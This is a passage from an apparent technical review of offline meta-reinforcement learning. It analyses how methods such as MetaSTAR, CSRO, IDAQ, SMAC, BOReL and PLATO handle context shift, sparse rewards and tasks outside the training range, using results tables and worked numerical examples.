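### From latent states to z

Qian and colleagues support MetaSTAR with two theoretical arguments. They argue that training the world model to predict latent vectors raises I(Z; X_t|X_b), the information z adds about outcomes. They also present an invariance theorem, which limits how much z can vary with the collector.

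The proof of the first claim begins by replacing z with the Transformer's summary hₜ, which assumes that both carry the same information about the next latent vector. They may not, because the small network that produces z could output a constant while hₜ still predicted well. The proof also treats the information that X_b carries about X_t as fixed because the dataset is fixed, but in MetaSTAR these variables are latent vectors, which change as the observation encoder learns.

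The invariance theorem rests on two premises. The first is that, once the task is fixed, the collector can influence z only through the states and actions it produces. This is correct, since the task determines the rewards and next states that follow from them. The second is that z's average divergence from a common distribution for the task is at most ε. According to the appendix, minimising the prediction loss ensures this property, called calibration, "up to a task-dependent constant absorbed into ε". Without a limit on that constant, a small prediction loss doesn't imply a small ε.

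According to the supporting remark, the inferred representations "cluster around a task-specific distribution" if the model is well specified and trained enough, but this doesn't follow from the published equations. The network that predicts the next latent vector receives hₜ and not z, and the task token comes at the end of the sequence, after all the summaries used for prediction. If we replaced the network that outputs z with one that recorded how skilfully the collector moved, the predictions and the prediction loss would stay the same, but z would vary with the collector within a single task. A low prediction loss therefore can't guarantee calibration.

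The FOCAL loss is the only term that acts on z directly, and it gives a reason to expect calibration only for behaviour found in the datasets. The world-model loss can still help indirectly, because the task token draws on layers that learned to represent dynamics and rewards. Qian and colleagues found that as long as the weight of the FOCAL loss was above zero, it mainly affected the speed of learning, which is consistent with these direct and indirect roles.

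Feeding z into the predictor, as UNICORN and Nakhaei and colleagues do, would raise the loss when z is wrong, but it wouldn't make z invariant. If z encoded both a cart's mass and the data collector's skill, the predictor could learn to ignore the skill and reach the same loss as if z encoded only the mass. The policy, however, takes all of z as input and might respond to a skill level that was absent from training.

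An ablation by Qian and colleagues shows that an encoder trained with a world model can still use the shortcut. They removed the previous reward from the observation, so the Transformer received only states and actions. Tasks in Point-Robot-Sparse differ only in where the reward lies, so the encoder could identify a task only by how the collector moved. The return dropped relatively little with stored context but became substantially worse with the agent's own context.

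## Gathering context in the new environment

Researchers can also reduce context shift at deployment by changing how the agent explores or which of its data reach the encoder. Most of these methods leave the trained networks unchanged.

### Random first steps

Ordinary exploration starts from a randomly drawn z, so the agent behaves from its first step as if it were in one particular task. CSRO's second component, which Gao and colleagues call non-prior context collection, avoids this initial guess. The agent first takes random actions for a set number of steps and stores the transitions. It then follows the usual loop, updating z after every step, and keeps the random transitions in the context used to compute the final z.

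Random actions favour no task on average, so the first z depends on their outcomes. In Point-Robot, random actions also collect rewards at positions that don't all lie on one straight line, which the encoder needs to tell two goals apart.

Gao and colleagues ran five methods with both kinds of exploration, over eight seeds. Each table cell gives the return with ordinary exploration, followed by the return with random first steps.

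| Method | Point-Robot | Half-Cheetah-Vel | Walker, varied physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO | −9.2 → −6.4 | −68.5 → −48.4 | 320 → 344 |
| FOCAL | −14.9 → −11.8 | −69.5 → −60.9 | 248 → 253 |
| CORRO | −10.5 → −7.8 | −92.1 → −65.6 | 275 → 313 |
| Offline PEARL | −17.8 → −17.0 | −162.8 → −133.7 | 262 → 285 |
| BOReL | −23.2 → −21.6 | −56.1 → −90.1 | 246 → 261 |

The average improves in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Several of the gains are within the noise, especially on the walker, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance. The gains are also limited. FOCAL scores −4.4 on Point-Robot with stored context, so random steps recover only about 30% of the performance it loses when it gathers its own context.

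BOReL's large drop on Half-Cheetah-Vel is the exception, and Gao and colleagues do not explain it. BOReL's policy acts on a belief about the task, which at the start should cover many tasks rather than one guessed at random. Its ordinary exploration may therefore not have the problem that random steps fix. That would explain why BOReL doesn't improve, but not why it loses 34 points.

The training data for Half-Cheetah-Vel came from policies that had already trained for at least 100,000 steps, so the encoder had probably seen little random behaviour. Random steps helped anyway, so an unfamiliar context can evidently be useful if it doesn't resemble the behaviour for a wrong task.

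Gao and colleagues tested whether a trained explorer would work better than random actions. They trained the exploration policy of MetaCURE, an online method, on the offline data. With this explorer, CSRO's return was lower than with ordinary exploration, at −13.2 on Point-Robot and −87.9 on Half-Cheetah-Vel. The researchers attribute this to the offline data, which keep the explorer close to recorded behaviour and leave it unprepared for new states.

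### When random actions are a poor choice

Random actions are reasonable in a simulator, where a fall does no harm. Random joint torques could damage a real walking robot, and nobody would allow random actions in a car or a hospital. Random actions also use up part of the agent's limited interaction with the new environment.

Even when random actions are safe, they may reveal little. Independent random moves mostly cancel, so the agent's typical distance from its start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Twenty steps of length 0.1 take a point agent about 0.45 from the start, compared with 2 in a straight line. With dense rewards this is often far enough, because the reward at every position gives some information about the goal. If rewards are rare, or if the agent must first grasp an object to learn how the task works, random steps will usually produce a context with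 no evidence about the task.

SELECT, the 2025 method of Li, Liang and colleagues, stays closer to the learned policy. While gathering context, the agent takes the action

a = π(s, z) + clip(ε),

where ε is Gaussian noise and "clip" limits its size. Li, Liang and colleagues call this proximal context collection.

Even small deviations can be informative. Suppose a Point-Robot agent has walked halfway to the arc at 90 degrees, and the goal is at either 60 or 120 degrees. Both goals are 0.62 away, so the reward is the same for either one. If noise pushes the point 0.1 to the right, the reward becomes −0.54 for the goal at 60 degrees and −0.70 for the goal at 120.

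However, noise around the policy cancels over many steps, so the agent still moves towards its guessed goal on average. An encoder that identifies tasks by direction of movement will therefore make the same mistake as before. The noise adds evidence about outcomes but does not remove the misleading evidence from behaviour. SELECT reuses CSRO's encoder, which should be less sensitive to that behaviour.

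### Trying guesses and filtering episodes

IDAQ (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains its networks with FOCAL and discards episodes that don't resemble the training data. According to its theory, which covers only some kinds of dataset, an agent's offline training is reliable on episodes that do resemble that data.

IDAQ explores by Thompson sampling. The agent draws a task variable z from its current belief about the task and acts on it for a whole episode. A score Q measures how unfamiliar each episode is. Adaptation has two stages.

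In the reference stage, the agent collects a batch of episodes using guesses drawn before it has any evidence. The program scores the episodes, sets a threshold δ at the lowest k% of the scores, and keeps the episodes within that range. With ten episodes and k = 20, for example, it keeps about two. The encoder computes a new belief from only the kept episodes.

In the updating stage, the agent repeatedly draws a z from the new belief and collects another episode. If the episode's score is below δ, the agent adds it to the context and the encoder updates the belief. The final policy uses only the episodes that passed.

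In Gao and colleagues' implementation, IDAQ stores the representations of all the training tasks and makes its first ten guesses by repeatedly picking the representation farthest from those it has already tried. At this stage, it keeps an episode only if the return is higher than in every earlier episode.

### Three ways to score familiarity

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared three scores. Two of them use an ensemble of L learned models, each predicting the reward and next state from s, a and z. For an episode of H steps, prediction error is the average mistake of these models:

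Q_PE = (1/HL) Σₜ Σᵢ (|rₜ − r̂ᵢ| + ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝᵢ‖),

where r̂ᵢ and ŝᵢ are model i's predictions for step t. Prediction variance instead measures how much the models disagree:

Q_PV = (1/H) Σₜ maxᵢⱼ (|r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ| + ‖ŝᵢ − ŝⱼ‖).

The return-based score needs no models. It is the negative of the average return over the episodes collected with the current policy, so a high return counts as familiar.

The earlier example with five actions shows how the scores differ. Every recorded action earned a reward of 1, so all the models predict 1 for any action. When an action fails online, the prediction error is 1, which correctly marks the episode as unfamiliar. The variance is 0 because all the models make the same wrong prediction. The return is 0 instead of 1, which also identifies the failure.

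The normal level of prediction error differs between datasets. An error typical of familiar episodes in one task family may indicate an unfamiliar episode in another, so no single k works well for every task family.

The next table gives returns on several test-beds. Each return is a fraction of an expert's, except on Point-Robot. "No filter" means FOCAL uses all its own episodes.

| Test-bed | Prediction error | Prediction variance | Return | No filter |
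|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Soccer | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Reach | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Sweep, medium-quality data | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Point-Robot | −5.7 | −21.3 | −5.1 | −15.4 |

The return-based score is best or close to best on all of them. Filtering by variance does worse than no filter on six of the eight test-beds in the full comparison, so a bad filter can do more harm than the unfamiliar data.

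### Why a high return can indicate familiar data

A policy trained on good data tends to fail in situations the data did not cover. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore infer that an episode with a high return probably resembles the data. On a training task, they measured the distance from each episode to the nearest recorded one and found that episodes with higher returns were closer.

The inference from a high return also depends on how common familiar episodes are. Suppose that 60% of familiar episodes and 5% of unfamiliar ones earn a high return. If half of all episodes are familiar, an episode with a high return has a 92% chance of being familiar. If only one in ten is familiar, the chance falls to 57%.

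The score also fails when the offline data are poor. Random behaviour earns low returns, so low-return episodes may resemble the offline data, and the filter would discard them even though the encoder could use them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend the score for medium or expert data. The return also cannot distinguish right guesses of z from wrong ones when a wrong guess barely lowers the return, as may happen when light and heavy robots can use the same gait.

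Choosing episodes by return filters the context, but it also searches for a z that works. If ten guesses are spread evenly around Point-Robot's semicircle, one will be within 9 degrees of any goal, or about 0.16 along the arc. An agent that repeated its best guess would end up near the goal without using the encoder. IDAQ's score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the encoder infers the task correctly from the filtered context.

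### Results on 50 manipulation problems

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested IDAQ on all 50 problems in Meta-World. For each problem, they trained on 40 versions with different goals and tested on 10 others, using data from scripted controllers, with six random seeds. They compared IDAQ with FOCAL, BOReL without known reward functions, and MACAW, which adapts by updating its weights. A score of 1 means performance equal to the expert's.

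| Method | Own context | Expert context |
|---|---|---|
| IDAQ | 0.73 ± 0.07 | – |
| FOCAL | 0.53 ± 0.10 | 0.67 ± 0.07 |
| MACAW | 0.18 ± 0.10 | 0.68 ± 0.07 |
| BOReL | 0.04 ± 0.01 | – |

FOCAL's score drops by 0.14 when it has to gather its own context, and IDAQ more than makes up for the loss with the same training. IDAQ's lead over FOCAL with expert context is within the margin of error, but IDAQ reaches that score without expert data. It may do so well because it tries several values of z and keeps those that earn a high return, whereas an agent given stored context uses the single z inferred from it, whether or not that z works.

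The benefit of filtering varies widely between tasks. IDAQ scores 0.96 against FOCAL's 0.58 on Plate-Slide-Back and 0.56 against 0.19 on Peg-Unplug-Side, but both score about 0.14 on Handle-Pull-Side. Filtering cannot help much if the trained policy fails with every guess about the task.

Gao and colleagues compared IDAQ with CSRO on their own data. CSRO was slightly worse on Point-Robot (−6.4 versus −5.2) but better on Half-Cheetah-Vel (−48.4 versus −60.9) and on the walker (344 versus 297). The two methods differ in their encoders as well as their exploration. Comparing IDAQ with FOCAL using random first steps is a fairer test of exploration alone, because both use FOCAL's training. IDAQ is far ahead on Point-Robot (−5.2 versus −11.8) and ahead on the walker (297 versus 253), and the two tie on Half-Cheetah-Vel, but IDAQ needs more exploration.

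### Practice without rewards

SMAC (semi-supervised meta actor-critic), a 2022 method from Pong and colleagues, lets the agent practise in the environment before it faces a new task. The agent receives no rewards during this practice. Rewards are often the hardest part of the data to obtain because someone has to define or measure them.

Pong and colleagues first examined the problem on Ant-Dir by giving one trained agent both stored context and context it had gathered itself. For each context, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution over z and a fixed prior. The divergence was much larger for self-gathered contexts, and the policy performed worse with them. With stored context the ant ran in many directions, as the tasks required, but with its own context it ran only up and to the left.

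Their explanation is that the encoder produces values of z that the policy was not trained on. Even harmless differences in how the robot is driven could cause this. If a person steered the robot smoothly to collect the training data, slight jitter in the learned policy may be enough to change z.

SMAC's offline phase trains an encoder, a policy and a critic, along with a reward decoder that predicts the reward from s, a and z. The practice phase then repeats these steps:

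1. The agent draws a random z and records a trajectory without rewards.
2. The program picks one of the offline datasets and computes a z from it.
3. The reward decoder uses this z to label the new trajectory with the rewards that task would probably have given.
4. The labelled trajectory joins the training data, and the policy and critic train on it. The encoder and the decoder stay fixed, since practice supplies no true rewards.

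Suppose the encoder outputs z = 1 for running left and z = −1 for running right when given stored contexts, but outputs 3 and 2 when given contexts the agent collects itself. The policy has never trained on 3 or 2, so its behavior is unpredictable. During practice it can learn that 3 means left and 2 means right. But if the encoder outputs 3 in both tasks, practice can't teach the policy to distinguish them. SMAC can therefore adapt the policy to a consistent shift in z, but it can't recover information that its frozen encoder discards.

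This limit may matter less in Pong and colleagues' experiments, because the behaviour in their data identified the task less reliably than the behaviour of separate experts for each task would. Their simulated locomotion data came from a single run of PEARL, in which one agent learned all the tasks. On a robot arm, a script performed a randomly chosen task that often wasn't the rewarded one, so the arm succeeded only 46% of the time.

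The tests covered five locomotion families and the robot arm, with four seeds. SMAC improved during practice on all six and often came close to an agent that practised with true rewards. It finished well ahead of BOReL on all six and of MACAW on five, although neither could use the extra data. The locomotion datasets contained only 1,200 transitions per task, so some of SMAC's improvement may come from having more data. Ant-Dir provides better evidence that practice reduced the shift in z. After practice, the ant ran in many directions with either source of context, while its exploration looked much the same as before.

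SMAC assumes that unrewarded practice is safe and that the reward decoder works in states the offline data did not cover. The decoder's reward labels also can't change how a body moved, so they are a less natural remedy when tasks differ in their physics. SMAC still improved performance on the Hopper and Walker task families, which have such differences.

### Selecting a representation at every step

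In *Meta-Normalizing Flow for Data-Limited Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Zhang (2026) filter representations instead of episodes. Their method, Meta-NF, uses UNICORN's encoder and decoder. After t steps, the encoder turns each transition into a separate candidate representation z. The decoder then reconstructs all t transitions with each candidate, and the agent chooses its next action using the candidate with the lowest reconstruction error.

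This resembles BATI's choice of z by likelihood, but it searches only values that the encoder has produced. If every transition leads the encoder to a poor value, there is no good candidate. The usual alternative is to average the candidates, which lets misleading transitions affect the result.

Meta-NF also replaces the usual Gaussian policy with a normalizing flow, a network that can represent more complicated distributions of actions. Liu and Zhang tested the two parts separately, mostly with 10 training tasks and 50 expert trajectories per task. The next table gives returns on new tasks over five seeds, first with averaging and then with selection.

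| Test-bed | Ordinary policy | Normalizing-flow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Robot | −17.3 → −15.2 | −17.4 → −14.5 |
| Ant-Dir | 32 → 222 | 116 → 433 |
| Cheetah-Vel | −310 → −347 | −162 → −149 |
| Hopper, varied physics | 136 → 137 | 256 → 233 |
| Walker, varied physics | 288 → 269 | 384 → 347 |

Selection helps a lot on Ant-Dir, where behaviour differs strongly between tasks, and it also helps when a cheetah must run forwards or backwards. It does not help when physics varies, and with the flow policy it lowers both averages, though the drops are within the noise. A single step may contain too little information about a robot's mass or friction, so averaging many noisy estimates could work better than relying on one. Most of the gain on Cheetah-Vel comes from the flow policy, which addresses policy shift.

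### Optimistic exploration with a behaviour foundation model

Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, avoid a learned context encoder altogether. A behaviour foundation model trains on data from one environment without any rewards. It learns a vector of features φ(s) for each state and a policy for every reward function of the form

r(s) = φ(s)ᵀz.

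It also learns each policy's successor features ψ(s, z), the discounted feature sums that FLORA's critic uses. Linear regression can then identify the task by finding the weights z that turn features into rewards. Normally this requires a large set of states with known rewards, but OpTI-BFM gathers the rewards through interaction instead.

After each step, it updates

V = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ and ẑ = V⁻¹ Σ φ(sᵢ)rᵢ,

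where ẑ is the current estimate and V records how much evidence the agent has about each feature. It then looks for the z that maximises

ψ(s, z)ᵀẑ + β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀV⁻¹ψ(s, z)).

The first term is the return the current estimate predicts. The second is a bonus for visiting features with little evidence, and β sets its size.

For example, let the two features indicate whether the agent is in the left or the right room, with λ = β = 1. The agent spends ten steps in the left room and receives 0.5 each time, so ẑ is about 0.45 for left and 0 for right. Suppose the policy for staying in a room has a discounted sum of 10 for that room's feature. Left then scores 4.5 + 3.0 = 7.5 and right scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent tries the right room. After ten steps there without a reward, right scores only 3.0, and the agent returns to the left room.

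The regression uses states and rewards but not the probabilities of the agent's actions, so it doesn't include the policy term. An unrewarded step counts as ordinary evidence, even if no similar episode appeared in training.

Rupf and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with four reward functions each. Within five episodes (5,000 steps), it matched a regression on 50,000 labelled states. Acting on a random z at every step produced less informative data, and changing z only between episodes slowed learning. They also prove that the total loss over n episodes grows no faster than roughly d√n, where d is the dimension of z, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes perfect successor features, rewards that are linear in the features up to noise, and a z that changes only between episodes.

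These results don't carry over directly to the agents in the rest of the literature. The pre-training covers one environment with fixed physics, and z describes only the reward, so z can't represent a change in physics such as a heavier body. The choice of data matters again if the features can't express the reward exactly. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that least squares then fits the most common states best. If most of these have low rewards, the estimate can be wrong about the few high-reward states, which matter most.

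### Discarding unfamiliar data or learning from them

Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a choice between trusting the offline dataset and trusting new experience. They choose the dataset because a few episodes provide too little data to learn a good policy from scratch. Pong and colleagues take the opposite view. A learned explorer can gather better data for identifying the task, so they don't want to remove the shift by making exploration conservative.

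Much of the disagreement is about what the agent can do before deployment. IDAQ keeps FOCAL's encoder, which may infer the wrong task from a failed episode, so discarding the episode is sensible. SMAC can use unfamiliar data because it first retrains the policy on such data, but this requires interaction before deployment, which an offline learner may not have. No published experiment compares the two methods on the same data and the same amount of interaction.

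Taking the first steps at random improved FOCAL's average return on all three test-beds without retraining, which is evidence against discarding all unfamiliar data. OpTI-BFM goes further and learns from every step, but only because its pre-training makes the link between states and rewards simple enough for regression. Keeping only familiar data therefore seems to be a substitute for what the agent needs, which is a task-inference method that remains valid for the data it collects.

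Filtering also depends on the agent producing at least one good episode. If every guess fails, IDAQ has nothing useful to keep. Gao and colleagues found this in a sparse-reward version of Point-Robot where no training goal was close to the new one.

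## Sparse rewards

If a task gives a reward only near its goal, an agent can explore for whole episodes without receiving one. Such sparse rewards worsen context shift, because few transitions distinguish one task from another. They also worsen policy shift, because the critic has few rewarded examples to learn from.

In the sparse Point-Robot that Dorfman and colleagues use, the point moves at most 0.1 along each axis per step and earns 1 for every step it spends within 0.2 of the goal. If it moves straight from the centre in steps of 0.1, its first seven steps earn nothing, whichever goal is correct, so the outcome term in the log-odds calculation is zero for these steps. In the stored data, however, the direction of the first step may already reveal the goal, so behaviour is the easiest signal for an encoder to learn. Encoders that average over transitions also have difficulty because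 one rewarded step in a context of 100 has a weight of only 1%, while nearly every step shows the direction of movement.

When a step earns no reward, the critic's target is γQ′(s′, a′, z), which is only the critic's own estimate, discounted. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the point can stay at the goal indefinitely, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An action that leads to the first reward eight steps later is worth 10 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 4.3, and one that wastes a step is worth 3.9, but both have an immediate reward of zero. If the critic overestimates the wasteful action by 0.5, the policy will prefer it, and no nearby reward will correct the error.

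Sparse rewards can prevent researchers from collecting useful data. Dorfman and colleagues used dense rewards to collect data for a four-legged robot because soft actor-critic produced no trajectories that reached the goal when trained with sparse rewards.

### What a miss reveals

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any of 20 places, and the agent tries one place in each episode. If it picks independently at random each time, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing the goal in all of its first 20 episodes. If it remembers its misses and avoids repeating them, it always finds the goal within 20 episodes and needs 10.5 on average.

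An ideal Bayesian agent does this automatically. After the first miss, the probability that the goal is in that place falls to zero, and the probability for each other place rises from 1/20 to 1/19. That miss provides only log₂(20/19) ≈ 0.07 bits of information, compared with 4.3 bits for a hit, but 19 misses in different places identify the goal as surely as one hit.

An encoder trained mainly on successes can't make this update. As in the left-or-right example, it can fit its data without using the reward, in this case by treating the place where the run ended as the goal. After a miss, it therefore sends the policy back to the same place.

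Dorfman and colleagues plotted the agent's belief about the goal during an episode. When the training data included misses, the belief began evenly spread along the semicircle and narrowed as the agent passed unrewarded stretches. It no longer settled on the first point the agent reached.

### Stored and self-gathered context

Qian and colleagues tested MetaSTAR, their world-model method, on four sparse-reward families with three seeds. The table gives each method's return with stored context, then with context it gathered itself.

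| Test-bed | FOCAL | CSRO | UNICORN | MetaSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Robot-Sparse | 28 → 5 | 13 → 4 | 40 → 6 | 42 → 21 |
| Cheetah-Vel-Sparse | 242 → 196 | 169 → 137 | 238 → 212 | 296 → 260 |
| Hopper-Param-Sparse | 88 → 84 | 83 → 79 | 85 → 81 | 90 → 89 |
| Walker-Param-Sparse | 76 → 76 | 75 → 75 | 75 → 74 | 81 → 82 |

On Point-Robot-Sparse, UNICORN nearly matches MetaSTAR with stored context, so its policy can reach the goal when z is right. With context it collects itself, UNICORN loses 85% of its return, while MetaSTAR loses half. CORRO, the next best method online, falls from 38 to 10. These three methods fail mainly in gathering or interpreting the context, not in the critic. FOCAL and especially CSRO do worse even with stored context, so they have an additional weakness.

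The older methods do about as well online as guessing the goal at random would, with UNICORN scoring 6 and FOCAL 5. If the rewards and step lengths match those of Dorfman and colleagues, an agent that goes straight to the goal is rewarded on about 52 of an episode's 60 steps. A random point on the semicircle is close enough to the goal to earn rewards about 12% of the time, so an agent that walked to one and stayed there would average about 6.

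FOCAL, UNICORN and CSRO still score poorly when given more episodes. In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues trained agents on the middle three quarters of the semicircle and scored the last of five episodes on new goals in that range. MetaSTAR scored 36, CORRO 17, FOCAL 5, UNICORN 4 and CSRO 2. Under the same assumptions, an agent that guessed at random within this range and returned to any place that gave a reward would average about 31 by the fifth episode, which only MetaSTAR exceeded.

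MetaSTAR's exploration may explain why it still loses half its return in the main test. It starts with random actions, and its context on this task is 30 steps long. In 30 random steps, the point would get more than 0.8 from the centre only about 4% of the time. No goal gives a reward within 0.8 of the centre, so the first z usually comes from a context without any reward. Qian and colleagues found that starting the world model's imagined transitions from eight real ones instead of one made little difference here. They suggest that the number of transitions matters less than whether any of them is informative.

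The losses on Cheetah-Vel-Sparse are much smaller, between 11% and 19%. The cheetah earns a reward whenever its speed is within 0.5 of the target, which lies between 0 and 3. A random constant speed would earn the reward about 31% of the time, and a cheetah accelerating from rest also passes through the rewarded range of every slower target. MetaSTAR scores 260 online, and CORRO scores 216. Qian and colleagues compare CORRO's 216 with MetaSTAR's score with stored context, 296, which makes the online lead look almost twice as large.

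### When the physics identifies the task

On Hopper and Walker, the source of the context changes the return by at most four points, possibly because the agent can identify these tasks without rewards. Within each family, all tasks have a target speed of 1.5 and differ only in body mass and friction, which affect nearly every step. The reward depends only on the robot's speed and effort, so the recorded movements already contain any evidence about the task that is lost when rewards become rarer.

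As with dense rewards, the scores can't show whether the encoders use that evidence. With stored context, every method scores between 83 and 90 on Hopper and between 75 and 81 on Walker, so z may hardly matter. Qian and colleagues' plots for the dense-reward Hopper slightly favour this explanation. MetaSTAR's representations of different tasks form distinct clusters, while those of the older methods, including UNICORN, overlap. Yet UNICORN's online return is slightly higher. A direct test would give each agent the z of a wrong task and measure how far its return fell.

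A simpler experiment by Dorfman and colleagues provides better evidence that transitions can replace rewards. In their Wind environment, a point must reach a fixed goal while an unknown wind pushes it by up to 0.05 along each axis per step. The reward is sparse, but one transition is enough to calculate the wind:

w = s′ − s − a.

The agent also has to use this information, since an uncorrected wind of 0.05 would push it 0.5 off course in ten steps. The BOReL method adapted within several steps and then moved in a straight line to the goal.

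Differences in physics don't help an agent tell tasks apart if it rarely encounters them. In Dorfman and colleagues' Escape-Room, a point must find an opening in a circular wall. The tasks differ only in where the opening is, so most transitions are the same in every task. BOReL did poorly there unless the researchers ran the data-collecting policies in one another's tasks. Doing this made little difference in Wind.

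### Keeping the episodes that earn a reward

IDAQ tries several guesses about the task and keeps the episodes with the highest returns. On their own version of Point-Robot-Sparse, Wang, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 7.78 for IDAQ and 0.83 for FOCAL over six seeds. IDAQ uses FOCAL's training, so its advantage over FOCAL comes from how it explores and selects episodes. These scores are on a different scale from MetaSTAR's 21, so they don't show whether IDAQ or MetaSTAR is better.

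Filtering episodes by return is especially useful when rewards are sparse and the training data contain mostly successes, because an episode that earns a reward resembles those data and also shows where the goal is. But IDAQ keeps any episode whose score is at least as good as its threshold, so if every episode in the first stage earns zero, they all tie and all these failed episodes enter the context.

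MACAW and a version of BOReL without known reward functions both scored 0.00 in the same test. Dorfman and colleagues had obtained far better results on such tasks with the full version of BOReL.

### Learning to search from direct runs

For the semicircle task, Dorfman and colleagues trained 80 agents on one goal each and kept their complete training logs. Once trained, each agent went straight to its own goal, so the logs consisted mainly of direct runs. BOReL learns to search from these logs in four steps:

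1. The program relabels the rewards in half of the trajectories, which turns successful runs in one task into misses in another.
2. A recurrent encoder, which reads a history one step at a time, learns to output a belief about the task in the form of a Gaussian distribution over five numbers. A decoder uses this belief to predict the rewards of the whole trajectory, including steps the encoder hasn't read yet.
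3. The program runs the encoder along every stored trajectory and adds the current belief b to each state, giving (s, b).
4. Soft actor-critic trains a policy on these extended states, without further interaction.

Adding the belief to the state lets the critic assign value to searching. Moving to the next stretch of the semicircle has some expected reward because the goal may be there. Once the agent has passed that stretch without finding the goal, moving there has no expected reward, even though the position is the same. Because each critic target links only one step to the next, the learner can combine short movements from different logs into a longer route, even if no single log contains a complete search.

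Searching along the semicircle is far more efficient than trying one random point per episode. The agent needs about 10 steps to reach one end and about 31 more to follow the semicircle, so it can check every possible goal within one 60-step episode. With random guesses, it would still not have found the goal after four episodes 59% of the time.

The trained agents searched along the semicircle in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second. The four-legged robot also learned to search, even when all its training trajectories started from one position and probably none followed the semicircle. In the first two episodes of a new task, BOReL earned considerably more reward than PEARL, although PEARL had trained online. BOReL also outperformed exactly computed Thompson sampling on a 5 × 5 grid. These experiments used three seeds. Qian and colleagues did not include BOReL in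 their comparison, so it's unclear how its exploration would compare with MetaSTAR's on the same data.

BOReL's theory requires complete trajectories from a policy that doesn't depend on the task. Logs from 80 separate agents violate this condition even after relabelling, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the learned search is optimal.

### Rewarding information

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCURE*, train a separate exploration policy to seek information about the task. Its reward for a step includes

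log p(r, s′|M, s, a) − log p(r, s′|c, a),

where M is the true task and c is the context so far. The difference is large when knowing the task would have made the outcome much easier to predict. In the example with 20 places, a first visit to any place provides 0.29 bits on average, and a repeat visit provides none. The explorer therefore has a reason to visit new places even though most visits earn no ordinary reward.

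Subtracting one prediction from the other also keeps the explorer from seeking out random noise. Zhang and colleagues added a region where one of the agent's observations was random. Even the model that was given the task had an average error of 1.31 there, but the information reward was close to zero, at −0.006.

On a sparse-reward Point-Robot task with four episodes, MetaCURE's explorer searched the possible goal locations efficiently, while PEARL covered only a small region per episode. However, MetaCURE trains online, so its explorer can visit uncertain places and learn from the results. The offline version of MetaCURE couldn't do this, and it did worse than ordinary exploration in Gao and colleagues' tests.

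## Tasks outside the training range

An agent can gather informative context and still fail because it was never trained on anything like the new task. A simulated cheetah trained on target speeds from 1.1 to 3.0 metres per second, in steps of 0.1, needs almost the same movements for a new target of 2.05 as for 2.0 and 2.1. A target of 4.0 is out of support because it is well beyond the fastest training task.

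### Where the split falls

Jeong and colleagues designed the tests of their method, PLATO, around this difference. From each task family's grid of 40 tasks, they use 20 for training and 10 at the extremes for testing. The other 10 lie between the training and test tasks and go unused. In Cheetah-Vel, the training speeds run from 1.1 to 3.0, and the test speeds run from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 3.6 to 4.0. In the Hopper and Walker families, the training tasks multiply the robot's mass or the ground friction by 0.66 to 1.52, and the test tasks multiply it by 0.44 to 0.53 or by 1.95 to 2.25.

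Headings have no highest or lowest values to hold out for testing, so Ant-Dir trains the robot on headings in the rear half of the circle and tests it on headings within 45 degrees of straight ahead. Every test heading is at least 45 degrees from the nearest training heading. In Ant-Goal, test goals differ from training goals in both distance and side. The training goals are on the right, 0.8 or 1.2 from the start, and the test goals are on the left, 1.6 from the start.

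Jeong and colleagues measured their "in-distribution" scores on the 20 training tasks, not on new tasks between them. The gap between their two scores therefore combines the effect of a task being new with the effect of it being outside the training range.

### Why a cleaner encoder may not be enough

The argument for PLATO is that the policy trains only on values of z from training tasks, so an out-of-support task produces a z outside the region those values fill. Networks are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, so the policy may act badly even if z describes the new task perfectly. A better encoder can't fix this, because the fault is in the policy. Jeong and colleagues add that packing the training tasks into a tighter region widens the gap. They conclude that the policy must practise on unfamiliar values of z, which the program must generate because no data exist for them.

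An unfamiliar task may not produce an unfamiliar z. The encoder wasn't trained on such a task either, and it might give a target speed of 4.0 the same z as 3.0. The policy would then receive a familiar z for the wrong task, and training it on unfamiliar values wouldn't help.

The argument implies only that a good encoder may not be enough outside the training range. Encoders still seem to matter there. FOCAL, CSRO, UNICORN and ER-TRL, which differ mainly in their encoders, have out-of-support returns on Walker-Friction ranging from 287 to 454. Qian and colleagues found that some methods that did well within the range did badly outside it, and they similarly suggest that reducing context shift alone may not be enough.

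### Practising on imagined tasks

PLATO keeps CSRO's encoder and a BRAC policy. At each update it takes the representations zᵢ of a batch of training tasks and computes their centre c and each one's distance from it, dᵢ = ‖zᵢ − c‖. It then pushes every zᵢ directly away from the centre:

z̃ᵢ = zᵢ + α σ (dᵢ/d̄)² · (zᵢ − c)/dᵢ.

Here d̄ is the average distance, σ is the standard deviation of the distances, and α sets the strength. The squared factor moves tasks near the edge much further than tasks near the centre. Suppose z is a single number, with four tasks at −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Then d̄ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1. With α = 1, the task at 0.3 moves to 0.525, well outside the training values, while the task at 0.1 moves only to 0.125.

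The program then imagines a few steps of the made-up task. Ten learned models, each trained on its own random sample of the data, predict the reward and the change in state from s, a and z. Starting from a real state, the policy acts on z̃ and the models' average prediction gives the next state. This continues for two to five steps. At step h, the program also records the disagreement uₕ, which is the variance of the ten predictions averaged over all outputs. It gives the step the weight

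wₕ = 1/(1 + λuₕ),

where λ sets how strongly disagreement counts against a step.

The policy trains on real data with the usual BRAC loss, and on the imagined steps it also maximises

wₕ [Q(sₕ, a, z̃) − η log π(a|sₕ, z̃)],

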